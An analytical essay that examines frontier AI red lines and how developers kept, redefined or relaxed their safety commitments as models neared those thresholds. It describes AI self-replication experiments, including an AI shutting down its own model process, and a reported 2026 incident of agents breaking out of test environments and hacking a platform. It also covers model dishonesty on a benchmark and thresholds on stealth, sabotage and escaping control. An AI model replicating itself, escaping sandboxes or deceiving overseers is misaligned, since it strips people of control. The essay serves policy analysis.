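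*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve included plans for updating the policy, which is sensible, but it is striking that four developers had provided for changing their commitments without setting out when they would stop developing a model.

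Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it thinks they allow "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores. Microsoft's reasoning has merit, because a precise number can still be wrong, and a model may reach it in a way that has little to do with the danger. But Microsoft then has to interpret its own words when it has the most to lose from a strict reading. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing, along with a qualitative threshold, a few examples of results that would and wouldn't meet it.

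### From one company's policy to a global campaign

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. It also promised to test its models again after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, so the policy had a written rule about margins from the start.

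In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

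IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers, who have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. This matters when a test is inconclusive. The imaginary developer whose model scored 8% could otherwise argue that the score was under the 10% threshold and go ahead. Under the statement's approach, the developer would have to show that the model's true rate was below 10%, and 200 calls would be too few to show that.

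Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Four more joined later. The commitments made one company's practice an industry standard, but each company could choose its own thresholds and decide what "adequately" meant.

Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an essay that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. His main example was an AI that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer would promise that if a model could do this, consumers would have no easy way to make it do so, and that it would delay the model if necessary. Someone who thinks such a model is 20 years away can accept this as readily as someone who expects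 it next year, because the promise costs nothing until the model exists. In a second essay that December, he sketched a list of "tripwire" capabilities that could trigger new safeguards, and offered it as a starting point for debate. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, so he was not a neutral observer.)

The "then" half of these commitments remained less developed than the "if" half. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, collected open research questions. The questions in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* include how to make thresholds harder to game and what to do when a model crosses one.

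The Global Call followed in September 2025. Its signatories, who now include more than 300 prominent figures and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They wanted to hold all developers to the same thresholds instead of letting each company write its own. The organizers deliberately didn't endorse any particular lines and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them collect signatures, since people can support red lines in general while disagreeing about specific ones.

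### Five weeks before the deadline

The Global Call has a deadline, but its success is harder to check because its organizers described it in two ways. The text calls for governments to "reach an international agreement" by the end of 2026. The organizers' suggested plan ends that year with either a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a statement by a group of ministers launching treaty negotiations. Governments could do either without agreeing to any binding limit.

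By late November 2026, governments had issued several declarations on AI safety, but none contained an agreed list of red lines. The closest was A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call asks UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. It doesn't specify the thresholds, and it isn't binding. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at first, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

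Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as warning there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreement without the United States would leave out the country where most leading developers are based.

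France did sign the next declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but set no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, so they have agreed to work on the test before agreeing on the threshold.

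Governments also failed to agree on one of the Global Call's examples of a red line, a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva decided instead to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They had already discussed the subject for more than a decade, and most supported work toward a treaty.

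On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they meet that timeline, they could finish almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

The organizers themselves were asking for less by then. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with two groups that run the Global Call, they noted that the Global Call had asked for red lines by the end of 2026. They then urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds, starting with a limit on AI that improves itself, and complained that companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits". This wasn't goalpost shifting, because they restated their original deadline and didn't claim to have met it. But if negotiations start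 in December, supporters should not present that as the agreement they originally asked for.

### Has AI already learned to copy itself?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed one of the Beijing red lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) counted a trial as a success if an AI system, without human help, created a separate working copy of itself that kept running. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 9 of 10. Neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the AI shut down the program running its own model.

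Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. But a single success is enough to show that a system can do the task, and OpenAI and Google had reported that their more capable models could not.

Most of the dispute is about whether this is what people meant by self-replication. The Fudan systems started on a computer that already held all their files. They didn't have to obtain their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), pay for computers, or hide from anyone who wanted to delete them. In some early trials a system copied itself to a second machine, but the researchers had supplied that one too. Autonomous replication as METR's survey describes it is much more demanding, because models must be able to spread across servers, manage their own deployment and earn money to keep themselves running.

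The choice of models also made the task easier. Anyone can download Meta's and Alibaba's models, whereas OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on protected servers. Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models because a copy that depended on OpenAI's server would stop working when OpenAI switched the server off. Their results therefore don't show that OpenAI and Google had misjudged their own models, which would have to steal their weights before they could copy themselves.

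Another objection is that the researchers told the systems to replicate, whereas the Beijing scientists and the Global Call's organizers were concerned with AI that copies itself without human approval. A defender of the Fudan claim can answer that the proposed ban covers systems *capable* of unauthorized copying, and that an AI able to copy itself on request could also do it unasked. That is a reasonable reading of the ban's wording, but these trials did not test whether an AI would copy itself unasked.

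The Fudan team had some support for its narrower definition. OpenAI had earlier listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, and the team's systems received only a short instruction. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the researchers argued that other groups had tested only separate subtasks, while they had tested the whole process. They also repeated their claim that AI had passed the red line.

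The critics weren't moving the goalposts either. In 2023, more than a year before the Fudan result, METR (then called ARC Evals) had defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new obstacles. The problem was that people had drawn a red line at self-replication without specifying whether a working copy was enough or the copy also had to be able to survive in the outside world.

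In April 2025, the AI Security Institute measured the parts of the broader definition separately with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests covered whether models could obtain resources, get hold of model weights, copy themselves onto new computers and stay there. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task, but on only 9 of 20 for the hardest versions. Models could already rent computing power and copy poorly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running for long. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, but were improving quickly.

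These scores are more informative than a yes or no because they show which obstacles remain, but they don't give the overall probability of success. A model with an independent 70% chance of getting past each of four obstacles would get past all of them only 24% of the time, though it could do better if it could retry after each failure. The tests covered models from early 2025, which are now far behind the frontier, so the institute's reassuring conclusion shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

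A red line at self-replication could also miss other ways of losing control. The Center on International Cooperation describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can break into another company's computers while its model keeps running on its developer's servers, and it would not have copied itself under either definition.

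## What developers did when their models reached the lines

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, also drew a line at self-replication, requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and it no longer thought that these abilities called for the stronger safeguards.

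To judge a revision like this well, a reader needs both the old and new texts and some idea of what the developer had learned in between. Developers whose models came close to a line have mostly done one of five things: kept the promise, replaced the evidence, redefined the threshold, changed the response, or made the response depend on their competitors.

### Keeping the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Its CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it would treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not show that the model was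 far enough below it.

Later that month, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tests that stand in for steps in making a weapon, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also told the company that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested.

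So Anthropic switched on the safeguards. It used separate AI models, called classifiers, to read what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, and block anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. It paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways of phrasing a request that get around a model's refusals. It protected the weights by limiting how much data could leave its systems and requiring two people to authorize sensitive actions. The classifiers used extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic reserved the right to switch the safeguards off if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

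This is the best example of a developer keeping its promise when the evidence was unclear. Keeping it was also fairly easy by then, because Anthropic had seen warning signs in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and started preparing early. In version 3.0, Anthropic counts this kind of pressure to prepare as one of the policy's past successes.

The record has two flaws. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of model weights, just before the company had to meet it. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026), a public log of the policy's revisions, calls this a minor change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day the news of ASL-3 came out, was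 much more critical of the company's conduct. The second flaw is that the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Anthropic disclosed this and said it was considering expanding the coverage.

An OpenAI model reached a higher line in September 2026, when the company classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some of its work, limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and launched Astra the same month. That is compatible with the promise, but outsiders can see only that OpenAI restricted access and must rely on its own judgment that the safeguards were adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from a nonprofit that works on large-scale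 risks, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

### Replacing the evidence

Another threshold in version 2.2, AI R&D-4, covered any model that could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. If a model reached it, the company would have to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

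Anthropic planned to use an easier test to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. A model that could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours could not replace a researcher either. Once a model passed the easier test, the company would start testing for the full threshold. The plan was sound, and Anthropic announced it in advance, but without specifying the later tests.

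That gap mattered for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, and the company acknowledged in its system card (a report published with a new model) that these tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the line. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, who were asked whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

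| Answer | First count | Count after follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic contacted the five who had said that replacing a researcher with the model was likely or already possible. Several had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic after reconsidering. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

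Critics objected, with good reason, that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers were inconvenient. Inconsistent answers justify contacting someone, but people who answered "unlikely" can be inconsistent too, for example by also reporting that the model does most of their work. If two of those 11 had changed their minds after a similar conversation, the final count would have been two out of 16. The five also worked for the company about to release the model, and presumably knew which answer would be simpler for it.

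The wording of the question had a less obvious flaw. Someone who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have answered "unlikely", so the survey result would still have been zero if all 16 respondents had thought this. But Anthropic's policy required it to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, and most people wouldn't call a 40% chance unlikely. The company could have asked each person for a probability and published the answers.

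Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had asked only heavy users, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. The new sample may represent the staff better, though heavy users probably know more about what the model can do. Either choice is defensible, but the change makes the two surveys impossible to compare.

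Anthropic disclosed all of this, including the first count. Because it had already introduced ASL-3 security for Opus 4, the main additional requirement if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have been the affirmative case. On 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covers some of the same ground. It had promised such reports when it launched Opus 4.5, because ruling out the threshold had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The public therefore got part of what crossing the threshold would have required, but Anthropic did not admit that the model might have crossed it.

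In Google's case, from the same month, the evidence may have been about a different model. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

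When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Her inference is plausible but unconfirmed, since a longer-reasoning mode can raise scores a lot without a new underlying model. Still, the commitment concerned performance, which had more than doubled on this test, so it seems to have applied whichever model Google was using.

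Two months later, Google rewrote the commitment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a full assessment of an updated model only if the model has new abilities or materially better performance and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition is sensible, since a model that gets much better at visual puzzles may be no more dangerous, but it means that a jump like Deep Think's no longer requires a full assessment unless Google believes it could undermine those reasons.

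### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds on 24 February 2026, two weeks after its statement on Opus 4.6, and has since revised them several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made by people with basic training | Significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Same as 3.0 |
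| Weapons made by stronger teams | Substantial help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | Significant help for groups such as moderately resourced teams with experts, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | The model can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, with potential damage like that of COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research | Lower threshold: automate an entry-level researcher. Higher threshold: dramatically speed up AI scaling | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

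Anthropic's policy no longer uses the entry-level researcher as a threshold. Anthropic replaced that threshold with a new category for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the company's work, while the new research threshold resembles the old higher one. Read alone, the last row of the table therefore gives the partly unfair impression that Anthropic raised the bar from one junior employee to its whole research staff, just as it was becoming hard to deny that models had met the lower bar. A system can fall into the new category without being able to replace any employee. It needs only wide access, some ability to act by itself and some ability to conceal what it is doing. The affirmative case was meant to address this danger, so the new category may be a better trigger for it than a comparison with a junior researcher.

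It was unclear whether doubling progress in version 3.0 meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI improves. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the second reading, which is harder to satisfy. In an example in version 3.4, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Researchers who got twice as much done might fall well short of that, because they would still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

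Choosing the stricter reading was reasonable, since the original text referred to compressing two years of progress into one. But Anthropic itself will now have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation, and then decide whether AI or extra staff and computing power caused the difference. It also included a more concrete alternative, which is met when AI can replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, but a company could automate much of its research before reaching that point.

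The threshold for stronger teams became harder to reach in one way and easier in another. In February, a model had to give "significant" help, and by July it had to replace a specialist whose skills perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would arguably have met the February wording, but it wouldn't meet the July wording if the team still had to recruit the specialist. But the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far greater. Anthropic also fixed the baseline by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a series of small improvements can't go unnoticed.

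Anthropic says in its log that it revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". That is the right kind of reason, because the company could have given it without testing any model. But Anthropic doesn't say in the log how its latest models had performed against the February wording, and readers need to know this to rule out goalpost shifting.

A developer can also change what a threshold means without editing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI stated at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the standard in its Preparedness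 Framework.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler (a former OpenAI employee) both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI described its original intention correctly, its reading worked in its favor, because a safeguard that depends on a condition nobody can test will never be required unless the developer treats the condition as met. Anthropic did that with Opus 4, while OpenAI treated the condition as unmet.

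Even when a limit is numerical, developers can dispute which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, though it could have included that exemption when it published the limit. Gallagher points out that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that writes and runs code than in one that only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

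Google has revised its thresholds more often than it has had to defend them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The first included a threshold for autonomy, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records, but autonomy is no longer a separate domain. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation and "sharpened" definitions of the existing ones. The stated aim was to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. Sharper definitions can also be narrower, and the announcement gives no examples of what the old definitions would have covered and the new ones would exclude.

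In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" below its critical capability levels. They cover models that could cause significant but not severe harm, and they trigger a lighter response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the change because Google will now manage some risks earlier. But the review also finds that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google doesn't explain. If a model could help with a chemical attack, Google can therefore choose the lighter response by describing the potential harm as significant rather than severe.

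The other tracked level is for stealth and situational awareness, which would help a model escape human control. It covers a model if Google can't rule out that human control is significantly undermined. The reviewer calls this wording vague and would like to know which tests Google will use, though it does at least put the burden of proof on the developer. However, Flynn and colleagues say an earlier version of the framework had exploratory *critical* levels for models that start to think deceptively. The closest equivalent is now a tracked level, for which Google doesn't require a safety case (its detailed argument that a model's risks are manageable), so the change may have downgraded this danger more than it added an early warning.

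Google also uses "alert thresholds", which are test results that warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may respond by updating it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Google announced this possibility in advance, and the change is reasonable if the old threshold was too sensitive. To show that it wasn't weakening a useful warning, Google would have to publish the old threshold, the new one and the test result that triggered the alert.

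### Changing the response

A developer can keep a threshold unchanged but promise less once a model reaches it. Anthropic made a small change of this kind after the first year of its safety policy. It had promised to test its models every three months but finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it reported the breach and extended the interval to six months, because rushed tests tend to be worse. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic probably deserves more credit for reporting the breach than blame for it. But it doubled the interval when an allowance of a week or two would have covered the delay.

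The changes in version 3.0 were much bigger. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and protection against the best-resourced attackers is now one of the industry recommendations. For itself, the company plans ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, better tests of its models' behavior, and reports that an outside expert will review.

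These plans are more detailed than the old promise, and some may do more good. In version 2.2, Anthropic did not fully describe ASL-4 and said only that it would add more information later. It now considers a specified list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. But a security research project can succeed without making the weights secure. In April 2026, the company announced that it had met its goal of launching the research projects and was replacing it with more detailed goals. Launching a project would not have counted as protecting the model under the old policy.

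The goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says they are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its own progress in public and try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to meet it. That last promise is aimed at goalpost shifting, but the word "simply" still allows Anthropic to lower a missed goal for another reason, and a company can usually find one.

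Responses can also become stricter. Google's new version raises the recommended security for models that reach a critical level for misuse, adding background checks for staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents and a round-the-clock incident response team. But Google DeepMind may accept less security than recommended if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies do for similar models.

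### Making the promise depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if safeguards weren't ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces this commitment back to the original policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to *Time* magazine by saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful developer stops, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

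Whether this argument is right depends on how much the careful developer's safety research reduces the risk from other developers. Suppose five developers each create a 1% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If one pauses and the loss of its safety research raises the risk from each of the other four to 1.3%, the total rises to 5.2%. If their risk rises only to 1.1%, the total falls to 4.4%. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of this effect, and it has a strong commercial interest in believing the effect is large. The company could also pause training new models and continue safety research on the ones it already has.

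Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay its most capable models. (It defines these as models that could fit two years of progress into one.)

- If it has such a model, or will soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

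Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners and the old promise would have restrained it most. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which it could have done without a policy.

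Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for the change. Gallagher reports him saying that the old version created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to one could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. His argument deserves serious attention from people who favor strict red lines, since the Opus 4.6 survey shows how much can depend on a few people's answers. A lighter penalty might lead developers to measure capabilities more honestly. Readers can check this argument, because if Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be quicker to announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

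Some people had expected the promise to fail. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that companies could and would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. They gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the forecast, but they made it 19 months before version 3.0. Anthropic could have foreseen this too, since it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It later learned that these competitors hadn't made equally strict promises and that governments hadn't required them to. That is a fair reason to reconsider a promise, although this one was valuable to the public largely because Anthropic had seemed willing to keep it when others would not.

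Anthropic withdrew the promise and published its reasons. This wasn't goalpost shifting in the strict sense, because the company didn't claim to be keeping the old promise under a new definition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the company for giving up on hard commitments, but thought it more honest to break them officially now than silently later. He would have objected more if Anthropic had changed the policy just before releasing a model.

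Google also makes its response depend on competitors, but less visibly. When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk from a model's misuse is acceptable, it considers, among other things, what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk. This is true of any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others, and the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major part in a decision, the company has to describe the competition in its public report and get approval from its board and the trust that oversees the company.

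In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of them wanted other companies to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and that none offered to go first. They also did not say what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. These statements are weaker commitments than the one Anthropic had just withdrawn, because a company cannot break them without written conditions to violate.

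### The "moving goalpost" criticism

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached red lines. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had undermined safety frameworks across the board. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a METR survey from about seven months earlier, lists all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

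Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Anthropic also got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, even though the reviewers urged it to restore the pause commitment it had weakened.

The critics already had firm views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share its concerns. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven reviewers made the "moving goalpost" complaint or only one or two. But at least for Anthropic, readers can check the central claim themselves by comparing version 2.2, which contains the unconditional promise,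 with version 3.0, which doesn't.

The developers' best reply is that capabilities turned out to increase gradually, with no clear point at which a model crossed a threshold. Each release was a little more helpful to a novice trying to build a weapon, whereas in 2023 it was natural to imagine that a model either could help or couldn't. The tests also became less informative as models approached the threshold. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status. By February 2026 the company was relying on the impressions of 16 employees. With its tracked levels, Google is trying to divide the gradual increase into more steps.

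This reply explains a lot about the disputes over evidence and definitions. When capabilities increase gradually, reasonable people will disagree about whether a model has crossed a line, and an honest company may have to redraw the line as it learns more. But such lines can still be enforced. Countries set speed limits even though there is no speed at which driving suddenly becomes dangerous. A developer can similarly choose a point at which it will act, such as a 10% chance that the model could help a novice build a weapon, and ask its experts for probabilities instead of a yes or no. Anthropic had already found a workable answer in 2025, when it couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the line and applied the stricter safeguards.

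The gradients also can't explain why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause. Kaplan told *Time* it was because competitors were racing ahead, which would have been just as true if every threshold had been sharp.

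## What can stop a red line from being reinterpreted

A developer can promise to pause and give up little until one of its models nears the threshold, but by then it has a strong reason to relax the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best for someone when they announce it may no longer be best when they have to carry it out.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want people to build on a flood plain announces that it won't pay for dams there. But people expect the government to protect the houses once enough of them exist, so they build anyway. This can happen even if the government is honest and makes the best decision available at each stage, because building the dams becomes the best decision once the houses are there.

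A developer can sincerely promise in 2023 to pause, then sincerely conclude in 2026 that pausing would do more harm than good. The promise is reliable only if something changes what the developer stands to gain or lose in 2026.

### Making it costly to back down

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. Schelling also pointed out that being open to lawsuits is useful, because a company that others can sue can make promises they will believe.

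The political scientist James Fearon studied a weaker restraint in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Leaders who make a public threat and then back down may lose support at home. Fearon called these losses audience costs and argued that they make public threats more believable than private ones. He later distinguished them from costs that leaders pay whether or not they back down, such as the cost of mobilizing troops. A published safety framework mainly creates audience costs. Money already spent on security is lost whether or not the company backs down, and it also makes the framework's promise cheaper to keep, as Anthropic found when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

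Suppose keeping a promise would cost a developer $100 million in delays, and an exposed breach would cost it $200 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 25%, the expected cost of a breach is only $50 million, so the developer gains by reinterpreting the promise. If the chance is 60%, the expected cost is $120 million, so the developer does better by keeping the promise. Adding a $1 million fine would hardly change either calculation.

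Audience costs seem to exist. In a survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that this disapproval was weaker when the president said new information had changed his mind. This leniency is reasonable if the information is real, but it also gives anyone who wants to drop a promise a motive to look for new information.

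### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government and others fighting in Syria that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus, but he didn't specify how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch", how certain the evidence had to be or what he would do.

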